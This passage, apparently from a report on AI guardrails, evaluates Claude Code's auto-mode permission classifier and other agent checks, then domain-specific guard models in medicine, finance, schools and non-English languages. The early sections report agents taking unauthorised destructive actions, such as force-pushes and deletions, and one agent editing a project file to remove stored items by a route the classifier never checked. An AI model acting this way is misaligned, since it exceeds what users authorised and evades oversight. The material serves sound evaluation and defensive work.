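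Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push until I review". The classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation at every check. In a long session, Claude Code summarises old messages to save space, and the classifier can no longer find a limit that the summary omits.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the fast check alone and then both stages together.

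| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In a session of 200 harmless actions, the fast check alone would cause 17 false alarms on average, close to the limit of 20 that stops the session. With both stages, the average is less than one, and Claude can usually recover from a false alarm by trying another route.

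As in any cascade, the second stage can remove false alarms but can't catch anything new. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then treated something the user had said as permission. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push. Reasoning may make such errors more likely, because it can produce a justification that wouldn't come up in a quick yes-or-no answer. Removing the user's messages altogether gave the fewest misses in Anthropic's tests, but auto mode then blocked things users had plainly requested.

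A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 30%. Misses are common enough to matter, but the sample is too small to tell whether auto mode misses one overeager action in ten or nearly one in three. The rise from 6.6% depends on only five or six actions, so its size is just as uncertain, though the larger synthetic test also shows a rise.

The selection of the 52 actions is probably a bigger problem than their number. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. The sessions also came from the company's own staff, who may give clearer instructions than other users do.

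Anthropic judged auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully reviewed each action. In August, it reported that changes prompted by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had since cut the miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. In another outside test, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of the classifier's effect, because fewer than 1 in 1,000 succeeded against Claude models without it.

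### AmPermBench

An independent test produced much worse figures. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Many requests were deliberately vague, and each environment contained similar items that belonged to other people or projects. The researchers tested auto mode in April 2026, soon after its launch, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent.

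Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected at least one item outside the authorised set, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions.

Somewhat under half of the misses never reached the classifier. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for removing a stored file, it often edited the project file that listed the stored items, which had the same effect. Auto mode didn't check edits inside the project, so 51 unauthorised changes went through. It still doesn't check them, except for edits to a short list of protected files and folders.

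Sending those edits to the classifier would not have solved the problem, because it missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it did assess, or 70%. Its decisions seemed to depend more on how dangerous an action was than on whether it was authorised. In high-risk settings such as live systems, the share of authorised actions that auto mode blocked rose from 9% to 35%, while the share of unauthorised actions it missed fell only from 88% to 75%.

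Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they wrote their requests to be ambiguous, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. The 81% figure applies to cases where a user's instructions leave the limits unclear, and it doesn't measure how often those cases occur.

### Was the permission ever stated?

A later study suggests that the classifier often lacked the rule it needed. In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same requests on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Their permission checkers allowed 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the unauthorised actions they assessed. The Claude Code figure is based on 24 actions, with a confidence interval from 35% to 72%, so it doesn't establish an improvement since April.

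The researchers then looked for the rule that made each action unauthorised. For 132 of 143 actions, the rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. For example, a request might say to delete old files for certain tickets, while the benchmark's answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions, both kinds of error fell.

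| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs from the earlier figures because the checkers sometimes reached a different decision when they reassessed the same action. The agents also behaved better, and none attempted an unauthorised action in 384 complete reruns with the limits stated.

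The benchmark's design doesn't fully explain auto mode's misses. Under auto mode's own principle, anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so vague requests should have led to more blocks. But applying that principle strictly would also have blocked many of the actions the answer key allowed. When a request leaves it unclear whether an action is authorised, it is usually best to ask the user, but the score counts only allowing and blocking, so asking earns no credit. Yang and colleagues also took the limits in their study from the answer key, which made them more complete than the limits users would normally write.

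Stronger models did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 only because the model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. False alarms on another set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

The study is also relevant to Anthropic's decision to withhold tool output from the classifier. With the original requests, adding the output to a common test procedure did not reduce misses, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding that it didn't help. Once the limits were stated, adding the output cut misses from 9% to 2%. The output may show that a job belongs to Alice, but this helps a checker only if it has also been told that the user may cancel only their own jobs. Claude Code now lets developers attach a trusted note for the classifier to a tool's result. Such a note could supply the owner's name without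 exposing the classifier to the rest of the output.

Even a checker that detects a missing permission may let the action through. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's checker rated 76 of 84 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, nearly always with a comment that the effect was small or reversible. That reasoning may be sensible for a scratch file, but it is a poor basis for cancelling a colleague's job.

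### Checking that a tool call is correct

An authorised tool call can still be wrong. In July 2026, *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three checks for such errors in 580 scenarios from areas such as customer service, email and finance. The first check looks for missing or invalid details in a call, the second for a required step the agent has skipped, and the third for irrelevant or repeated calls. In the medicines assistant, the first might catch a refill order with no tablet strength, and the second an order placed before the assistant had checked for drug interactions. If a check fails, the agent receives an explanation and can try again up to twice before a person takes over.

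With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the checks turned 30 of 151 failures into successes (19.9%) and caused 2 of 429 correct runs to fail (0.5%), raising the success rate from 74.0% to 78.8%. Across six models, the checks raised the success rate by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points, more than extra safety instructions in the system prompt did.

Naik and colleagues call the three checks lightweight and rule-based, but a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, carried them out. The same model generated the scenarios and graded the results, so some of the gain may come from steering agents towards answers that this model rates highly. However, its grades matched human judgements in 56 of 60 sampled cases. The low rate of spoiled runs is encouraging, but four in five failures remained, and the study did not test whether users had authorised the actions.

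### Limiting what the agent can do

In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) argues that filtering alone usually can't make an agent safe if it has broad access to tools. His example is an agent that buys supplies for a company. It gets only purchasing tools and limited credentials, it can order only from approved suppliers, and a person must approve any order above €5,000. Because the supplier and the price are known before the order goes out, software can enforce these limits exactly. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly is too open-ended for such a rule, so Koch leaves it to design, audits and human review.

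Koch makes this argument about design without offering an experiment, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose the medicines assistant tries to change another patient's prescription 100 times a year. A filter with a 17% miss rate lets through about 17 of these attempts, and one with an 81% miss rate lets through about 81. If the assistant's credentials work only for the signed-in patient's record, none of the attempts succeed. This limit holds however persuasive an injected instruction is, and nobody has to infer what the user meant.

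Anthropic tells organisations to use a separate deny rule for actions that must never happen. This rule acts before the classifier, and neither the classifier nor the user's request can override it. A sandbox also confines commands to certain files and network addresses, which limits the damage from anything the classifier wrongly allows.

Permissions have to restrict every way of reaching a protected resource, not just one. In AmPermBench, a rule against the deletion command would not have stopped Claude from editing the list of stored files. Tight limits also take work to maintain, because each new task may need new access. Users who find the limits too annoying may approve everything in advance, as many Claude Code users did. Permissions also cannot prevent mistakes in the actions they allow. For example, an assistant that is allowed to cancel a patient's prescriptions can still cancel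 the wrong one.

The owners of the medicines assistant can reduce that last risk by making the action reversible. The assistant could mark a prescription for cancellation, tell the patient which medicine it is, and let the pharmacy's software complete the change a day later. If the assistant chose the wrong prescription, she would have time to correct the mistake before her epilepsy tablets were cancelled. If she has more than one old prescription, the assistant can ask which she means.

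## Fitting guardrails to a field of use

Delaying a prescription's cancellation by a day is a good safeguard only if pharmacies can work that way, which a pharmacy worker has to confirm. General guardrails contain little such knowledge, and their usual categories leave out harms such as the one from the tapering schedule in the epilepsy lawsuit. A company that deploys a model in medicine, finance or schools therefore has to add rules specific to that field.

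### From a list of harms to working checks

The owners of the medicines assistant should begin by consulting people who deal with medicines every day. Pharmacists know which mistakes patients make with tablets, and poison-centre nurses know what frightened callers ask. Asking each person to describe the last ten cases that worried them will probably produce a better list of harms than asking about "risks" in general.

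For each harm, the team then chooses the simplest check that can detect it, and decides what the user gets when the check intervenes.

| Harm | Check | What the user gets | Who handles doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toxic dose for someone at risk of suicide | Guard model on the question and the draft | Poison centre and crisis numbers, no number of tablets | Pharmacist with crisis training |
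| An adult dose for a child | Rule comparing the patient's age with the leaflet's, then a support check | The right leaflet, or a pharmacist's number | Pharmacist |
| A home-made plan for stopping a long-term medicine | Guard model with a written policy | A warning about stopping suddenly, and how to reach the prescriber | Pharmacist |
| Use of a recalled product | List of brands and batches | The recall notice | The list's owner |
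| Access to another patient's record | Credentials that open only the user's own record | A message that the record is unavailable | Security staff |

The fallback answers need as much thought as the checks. A patient who asks how to come off epilepsy tablets and gets only a refusal may stop taking them abruptly, which is the harm the check was meant to prevent.

Next, the team collects real messages in log-only mode. Two pharmacists label each message independently, and a third settles disagreements. If the first two often disagree about the same kind of message, the policy is unclear, and the team should rewrite it before adjusting any model. Each harm needs enough examples of its own. At 95% confidence, a check that catches all of 10 harmful examples could still have a true recall as low as 74%, while one that catches all of 60 has a recall of at least 95%. The team can then set a threshold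 for each harm based on how much damage its misses and false alarms would do.

After launch, the team can use incidents to find what needs revising. Suppose the assistant gives someone a plan for halving their antidepressant dose. If the list of harms mentions only epilepsy drugs, it is too narrow. If the policy forbids plans for "stopping" a medicine and the user wrote "cutting down", the policy's wording is at fault. If the message scored just under the threshold, the team should examine the threshold and the model that scored the message. If a pharmacist released the answer, the team should examine the review queue. Blocking the word "halve" would fix none of these problems. The team should also add the incident to the test set, but it still needs a fresh random sample to measure error rates, because past failures don't resemble ordinary traffic.

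### Writing the policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that take a written policy along with each message and decide whether the message violates it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that the policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and short examples of borderline cases. A policy for human reviewers could have the same structure.

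For the medicines assistant, the instruction might be to decide whether a message asks for help in stopping or reducing a prescribed medicine, and to answer "allowed", "violation" or "pharmacist". The definitions would cover any lasting reduction in dose, including skipped doses. The criteria would allow questions about risks and forbid the assistant from designing a reduction. The examples do much of the remaining work:

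| Message | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Why is it risky to stop epilepsy tablets suddenly?" | Allowed | Asks for an explanation |
| "Write me a plan to come off my epilepsy tablets by June" | Violation | Asks the assistant to design a reduction |
| "I keep forgetting my evening dose. Can I drop it for good?" | Violation | A lasting reduction, though the user doesn't call it one |
| "My doctor said to drop 25 mg a week from 100. What do I take next week?" | Pharmacist | Follows a plan that the assistant can't verify |

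OpenAI advises against using words such as "generally" and "usually" in a policy because they don't specify the exceptions. The policy should also state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. For example, if someone asks about stopping a medicine after taking too much of it, the emergency rule has to come first. OpenAI also recommends manual review for ambiguous cases, especially where regions or languages differ. Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 English words) work best, although the models can handle about 10,000 tokens.

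### Trained classifiers and written policies

A conventional classifier learns from thousands of messages that people have labelled under a policy. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, the classifier never sees the policy and has to infer the rule from the labels. It may infer the wrong rule: if most of the violations in its training data mention epilepsy, it could learn to flag epilepsy and miss the same request about antidepressants. The classifier runs quickly and takes little compute, but changing the policy requires new labels and more training.

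A developer can change gpt-oss-safeguard's policy by editing the policy text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with others, including Safety Reasoner, a similar internal OpenAI tool. In the first test, each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it was right about every policy.

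| Model | Right on all policies | F1, OpenAI moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

A result of 46.3% is better than it sounds, because the model has to get every policy right at once. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used, so outsiders can't work out the accuracy on a single one. It also doesn't report the number of test items, and the three-point lead over gpt-5-thinking could be partly chance. The gain of almost 14 points over gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI used to make the larger safeguard model, is better evidence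 that training a model to follow written policies works.

Each additional policy in the prompt causes what the user guide calls a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. The medicines assistant's operator could avoid this by checking each policy in a separate call, but would then pay for a dozen calls to check a dozen policies.

OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It gives no figures, but a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. Collecting that many examples takes longer when violations are rare. If 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's million daily messages breaks a rule, 10,000 violations arrive in ten days. If only 1 in 100,000 asks for a tapering plan, the same number takes almost three years. A written policy is therefore the obvious choice for rare or new harms,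 and a trained classifier for common harms whose definition has settled.

Classifiers and reasoning models also work well together. OpenAI uses small classifiers with high recall to find messages about biology or self-harm, then has Safety Reasoner examine those messages. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all the computation in some of OpenAI's 2025 launches. A smaller company could have a reasoning model label its traffic under a written policy, ask pharmacists to correct a sample, and train a classifier on the result. The classifier would inherit any mistakes the pharmacists didn't find.

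gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before it answers, which helps a policy team find ambiguous wording. OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy. A reviewer can use it as a clue to what went wrong but shouldn't file it as the official reason for a decision.

### Routing to specialist checks

One guard model may have to apply rules that have little in common. For example, a rule on hate speech would not catch an agent that deletes a user's emails without permission. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that such rules interfere with one another when a single model has to learn them all.

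RouteGuard first uses a router model to decide which of five fields a conversation might concern: agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct or social risks. A small specialist model for each chosen field then checks the conversation, and RouteGuard reports every violation they find. If the router chooses no field, the conversation passes as safe without a specialist check.

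To test it, Mo and colleagues built GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations from nine older datasets, relabelled under 15 categories of harm. Three commercial language models agreed on the labels for 20,133 conversations, and people decided the labels for the other 12,327. Models alone therefore supplied 62% of the labels, although Mo and colleagues call GuardZoo human-annotated. They kept two of the nine datasets out of training to test how well each system handled unfamiliar material.

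| Test material | Task | Best single trained model, F1 | RouteGuard-8B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | Safe or unsafe | 91.4 | 91.5 |
| Same sources as training | Which categories | 71.8 | 72.2 |
| New sources | Safe or unsafe | 66.1 | 66.3 |
| New sources | Which categories | 46.4 | 53.0 |

Routing made almost no difference to whether the system recognised a conversation as unsafe. It mainly helped the system identify the category in unfamiliar material. This is useful if the category determines the reply, as when the medicines assistant has to choose between a crisis line and a poison centre. A system that gives every blocked message the same refusal gains very little from a router.

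The specialist guard models had mixed results. For agent safety, a specialist with 0.6 billion parameters scored 94.4, against 83.1 for a general guard model with 8 billion. On non-violent misconduct, a general model the same size as the specialist scored slightly higher, 82.6 to 81.5. A company could reasonably add a specialist only where its general model is weak.

Routing also makes it easier to add a field. Mo and colleagues trained a new specialist, left the others unchanged, and retrained the router on 20% of the data from all the fields. When they instead trained a single model on one new field after another, it became worse at identifying categories. Retraining the router requires keeping examples from every earlier field, which may be awkward when those examples are patients' messages.

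*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's system of the same name, which runs all its detectors on every message in parallel instead of using a router. Some detectors classify text, some extract personal data, and others compare text with reference material. A separate policy manager then decides how to respond to their findings, for example by masking a name or displaying a warning. A bank and a hospital can therefore use the same detector for personal data but respond differently to what it finds. IBM keeps the detectors small because running a large model for every kind of harm on every message would be expensive.

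### General guardrails on financial questions

*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much general guard models miss in a specialised field. The researchers work at Bloomberg, which sells data and software to financial firms. They drew up 14 categories of risk for investment firms, brokers and their technology suppliers. Some are familiar, such as offensive language and personal data, while others come from financial rules, such as disclosing confidential information about a deal, suggesting trades that manipulate a price, or advising someone to buy a share. The last two categories leave room for local law and the particular product.

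A general standard can be too lenient for some fields. The benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group, accepts financial advice if the model adds a disclaimer. That may not be enough for a broker, who has a legal duty to act in the best interest of ordinary investors.

The test data came from four red-teaming events, in which participants tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. Annotators judged 5,898 of 10,400 queries and 772 of 7,340 answers unsafe. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guardrail should block.

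| Guard model | Unsafe queries caught | Unsafe answers caught | False alarms on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 1% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 12% | 0.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 11% | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 2% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma, financial categories added to prompt | 35% | 25% | 32.8% |

Part of this failure was inevitable, because the models in the first four rows had no rule against advice to buy shares. Adding the financial categories to the prompt didn't help much. Llama Guard then caught only 2% of unsafe queries. ShieldGemma caught 35%, but it flagged ordinary business questions almost as often, so its flags would be nearly useless in live traffic. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that training had tied the models to their original categories. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard to avoid that problem, but released it six months after this study.

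The models also did badly on harms they were designed to detect, such as violence, illegal drugs and self-harm. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.94 on its developers' own test and 0.34 on these categories in the Bloomberg data. ShieldGemma's scores were 0.83 and 0.55, and AEGIS's were 0.76 and 0.58. This is the study's strongest evidence because, according to the researchers, different definitions explain little of the drop.

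Definitions do matter in other cases. None of the eight set-ups flagged the query "but Indian Govt is corrupt right?", which the researchers count as a simple miss. It is a failure for a financial information company, which has good reason to keep its research tool away from that question, but a general assistant should probably answer it.

### A guardrail for school pupils

Schools forbid many subjects that are harmless for adults. *Building a Domain-specific Guardrail Model in Production* (Niknazar, Haley and colleagues, 2024) describes an early guard model for American schools, made by Emergence AI with researchers at Stanford University. The team produced 23,304 queries from 100 unsafe topics, 50 controversial or irrelevant ones and 120 safe ones. They first labelled each query according to its topic, but these labels proved unreliable, so they reclassified the whole collection and ended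 with 9,053 inappropriate queries.

One example was a question about whether everyone who practises certain religions is an extremist. The trained model scored it only 0.2 for toxicity but 1 for religion, and marked it inappropriate. A general toxicity filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have let it through.

The service had to handle 50 queries a second and return half its replies within a second, so the team shortened the prompt and replaced the model's long output with a compact code. Recall fell from 80.8% to 74.2%, and false alarms fell from 7.6% to 6.4%. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 120 inappropriate and 172 appropriate queries. If so, the faster version missed eight more inappropriate queries and raised two fewer false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for its recall would then run from 66% to 81%, so a school couldn't tell whether the model misses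 a fifth of inappropriate queries or a third.

The topic list classes divorce and separation as controversial or irrelevant, and therefore inappropriate. A teacher may not want a chatbot to discuss divorce in a science lesson, but a child whose parents are separating may ask about it because nobody else is available. A fallback that suggests talking to a teacher or school counsellor would be better for that child than a message saying the question is inappropriate.

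### Drug names in safety reports

In medicine, one wrong word can matter more than the tone of the whole answer. Hakim and colleagues built guardrails for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects after they go on sale. These guardrails combine drug-name checks, uncertainty scores and human review.

Combining drug-name checks with uncertainty scores makes sense because they catch different kinds of error. Hydralazine treats high blood pressure and hydroxyzine treats anxiety. A model may confuse them and still produce a low uncertainty score, but a program that compares the names in the model's text with those in the original report would find the mistake. The program needs a dictionary of brand and generic names to avoid false alarms, and it can't detect a wrong dose of the right drug. For such errors, uncertainty scores can direct a reviewer to doubtful passages,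 which the reviewer then has to compare with the source.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an AI system that acts on prescriptions instead of only writing about them. State and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived those requirements for the company Doctronic, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

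The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic's system to renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start or change a treatment, or renew controlled substances. It verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the old label, and checks a national prescription network for a more recent version. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If it finds conflicting information or an unusual case, it must pass the request to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any time.

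Human review decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors check every decision before a prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

These totals combine all patients. Some accounts describe a separate initial batch for each class of drug, which would have been a better test. The list has nine classes, and only 5 of its 192 drugs are in the class for preventing blood clots. If every drug were prescribed equally often, six or seven of the first 250 patients would be taking one of those five. Doctors could review seven such cases and find no mistakes even if the true error rate were as high as 35%. Setting a minimum number of cases for each class, with larger numbers for the riskiest drugs, would fix this but would lengthen the first phase.

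The agreement also names the measures the state will track, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no acceptable level for them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it moves to the next phase. A number fixed in advance would make it harder to lower the standard later.

The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, TechTarget reports. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations at first and 97% after a second review. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes. The state has started an independent review.

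The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, adds that doctors agree with the system as often as they agree with one another. It describes the system as generally overcautious and says the disagreements mostly carry mild risk. If the independent review confirms this, it is a good result, since no system can match every doctor when doctors disagree with one another. But two doctors can agree and both be wrong, particularly if neither has the patient's full record. Yesil similarly argues that agreement measures whether the system followed the protocol and can't prove that renewals avoid harm over time.

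By these figures, the third phase would also reveal little. The system would renew 720 out of 1,000 requests. If doctors would still dispute 3% of those renewals after a second look, or about 22, a random sample of 5% to 10% would include one or two of them. Sampling could detect a sudden collapse in quality but would probably miss a problem with one drug.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the programme. They objected that the state had not consulted them, and that patients who keep refilling a medicine without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Department of Commerce refused the next day, because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and patients had to see a doctor at regular intervals. That answer is fair for the first phase but weaker for later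 ones, because a check on single renewals isn't designed to detect when the treatment as a whole has become wrong, which can happen even if each renewal is acceptable by itself.

A questionnaire also can't supply a measurement that nobody has taken. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but Doctronic's system can't. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record. The state's slides list changes to the pilot, including better requirements for records, the removal of one drug from the list and clearer procedures for others.

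### Whether specific guardrails beat general ones

A specialised guardrail has an advantage in any test that uses its own policy, because a general model loses points for following different definitions. GuardZoo gives an idea of the size of this advantage. Qwen3Guard-8B, a general guard model, had an F1 of 80 for recognising unsafe conversations and 38 for naming the categories. Training on GuardZoo's labels raised these scores to 91 and 72.

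The same trained Qwen3Guard model scored only 37 and 23 on the two sources that Mo and colleagues had held back. Llama Guard 3, which had been within two points of it on familiar sources after the same training, scored 66 and 46. A company choosing between the two on its own test set would have had no warning of that difference. The researchers don't report how the untrained versions did on the new sources, so it's unclear whether training made Qwen3Guard worse there or the material was harder.

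The school model has a similar weakness. On comments from news sites, it caught 50% of the toxic ones, while Google's Gemini Pro caught 79%. On comments from Wikipedia, the school model caught 90% and Gemini caught 96%, but the school model had the higher F1 because its precision was much better. Neither collection resembles children's questions, and Gemini has changed a great deal since 2024. Still, a school that replaced its general filter with this model could have been less protected against ordinary abuse.

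People who call for specific guardrails often have evidence like the Bloomberg study in mind. The study shows that the general guardrails of its time were inadequate for finance, but it doesn't test a financial guardrail, so it can't show how much better one would be. The case for specific checks is strong where a field has harms that general models have no category for. Where both kinds of guardrail cover a harm, a company should keep the general filter and measure whether the specific one catches anything more.

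### Upkeep and blocked professionals

Editing a written policy takes minutes, but relabelling the test set takes much longer. Suppose the medicines assistant covers 12 harms with 300 test messages each. Two pharmacists who each spent a minute on every message would need 120 hours between them, plus time to settle disagreements. A change to one rule might affect only 300 messages, or ten hours' work, if the team has kept the labels for each harm separate.

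The list of harms also goes out of date, and checks built from it can't reveal harms it omits. To find these, pharmacists could read a few hundred random conversations each month without a list of categories and mark any answer they would have been unhappy to give themselves. In Bloomberg's data, only 10 queries were labeled as discrimination, partly because the participants were reluctant to write such things. Practitioners may likewise leave out harms that embarrass their profession, so the team should also ask patients and read complaints.

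A specific guardrail often blocks professionals' questions because their ordinary work resembles the harms on the list. Suppose 2% of the assistant's million daily messages come from nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and the checks wrongly block 15% of those but only 0.7% of everyone else's. The overall false alarm rate is about 1%, which looks acceptable, but 3,000 of the roughly 9,860 daily false alarms fall on this small group. The owners would discover this only if they counted false alarms among professionals separately.

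A separate service for verified staff would help more than a higher threshold for everybody. A nurse who asks how many tablets are dangerous for a toddler could sign in through her hospital and get the toxic dose per kilogram, while the public assistant still gives the poison centre's number. Both services could use the same detectors with different policies, as OneShield's design allows. The hospital would have to withdraw her access when she leaves, and the services' owners would need separate test sets of questions from nurses and from the public.

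## Languages, cultural norms and national rules

A parent in Singapore might write to the medicines assistant, "My girl makan my tablets leh, how many dangerous?" "Makan" is Malay for "eat", and "leh" is a particle common in Singapore's informal English. A keyword rule that requires a word for a child near "swallowed" or "ate" would not match this message, and a guard model trained on standard English might not classify it as an emergency.

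A guardrail can also process a language well but apply another society's norms. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) gives the example of the question "Is it OK to eat frog meat?" A model might answer that frog is safe and a delicacy, which a general harm filter would pass even though it conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies. A state's law can also require a service to block content that neither the company nor its users would choose to block. Chinese standards, for example, list content that harms the country's image among the risks a service has to control.

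More training data in the right language can correct a misreading, but a company still has to decide whose norms to apply. It also has to follow the law where it operates, even if its users object.

### Guard models outside English

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models, general language models and commercial services in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For one part of the test, native speakers corrected machine translations of 600 examples from English safety tests. For another, the team collected things people should not do in each country and wrote prompts asking a model to encourage such behaviour. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise precision across all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 100.

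| Model or service | Translated tests, English | Translated tests, regional languages | Local taboos, English | Local taboos, regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 92.3 | 65.2 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 90.6 | 55.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 46.0 | 32.4 |
| OpenAI moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 | 45.5 | 40.3 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 | 37.6 | 30.2 |

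The average score on the translated prompts was 5.7 points lower in the regional languages than in English. Tamil and Burmese had the worst results. The average score on prompts about local taboos was about 36 points lower than on the translated tests, even when the prompts were in English.

Tasawong and colleagues attribute the larger drop to missing cultural knowledge, but some of it comes from using precision as the measure. Precision depends on the share of prompts that are harmful, which is about 58% for the translated prompts and 24% for the prompts about taboos. A check with 90% precision on the first set would have only 67% on the second, at the same recall and false alarm rate. This doesn't affect the gap between languages, which compares versions of the same prompts.

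The choice of guard model matters a lot in Arabic. For *SalamahBench* (2026), two experts labelled each of 1,440 model responses in six varieties of Arabic. Qwen3Guard matched the human labels for 84.7% of responses, Llama Guard 4 for 65.3%, and PolyGuard, built for 17 languages, for 59.0%. A majority vote of the three matched them for 67.8%, much worse than Qwen3Guard alone.

A word list did worse still in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a comparison across eleven languages. Its accuracy, averaged over harmful and harmless texts, was between 43% and 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its two kinds of error were strongly linked. It blocked a lot of harmless text in the languages it covered well and let harmful text through in the others. Like the commercial moderation services that Hartmann and colleagues audited, it often relied on names for groups of people to catch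 harmful text, and the same words caused many of its false alarms. Adding more words to a thin list may therefore only replace misses with false alarms.

The largest models now have much less trouble with other languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test of harmful requests in ten languages on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in languages with little training data, such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, was within one percentage point of the rate in English and other widely used languages. These figures describe the models' own behaviour, so in some languages a small guard model may now be less reliable than the model it guards. The owners may do better to use a large general model as the check, despite the extra delay and computation.

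A guardrail's results in English are a poor guide to its performance in other languages. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, every family of models did best in English, where gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 97. Thresholds also need separate tests in each language. In the Southeast Asian study, the F1 scores of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 peaked at a threshold near 0.1, far from the usual 0.5. The owners of the medicines assistant should label some messages in each language they support and use them to set the threshold for that language.

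### LionGuard 2 and Singapore's mixed speech

Singaporeans often combine English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in one sentence, a way of speaking called Singlish. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, for such text. The agency uses the filter in its internal systems.

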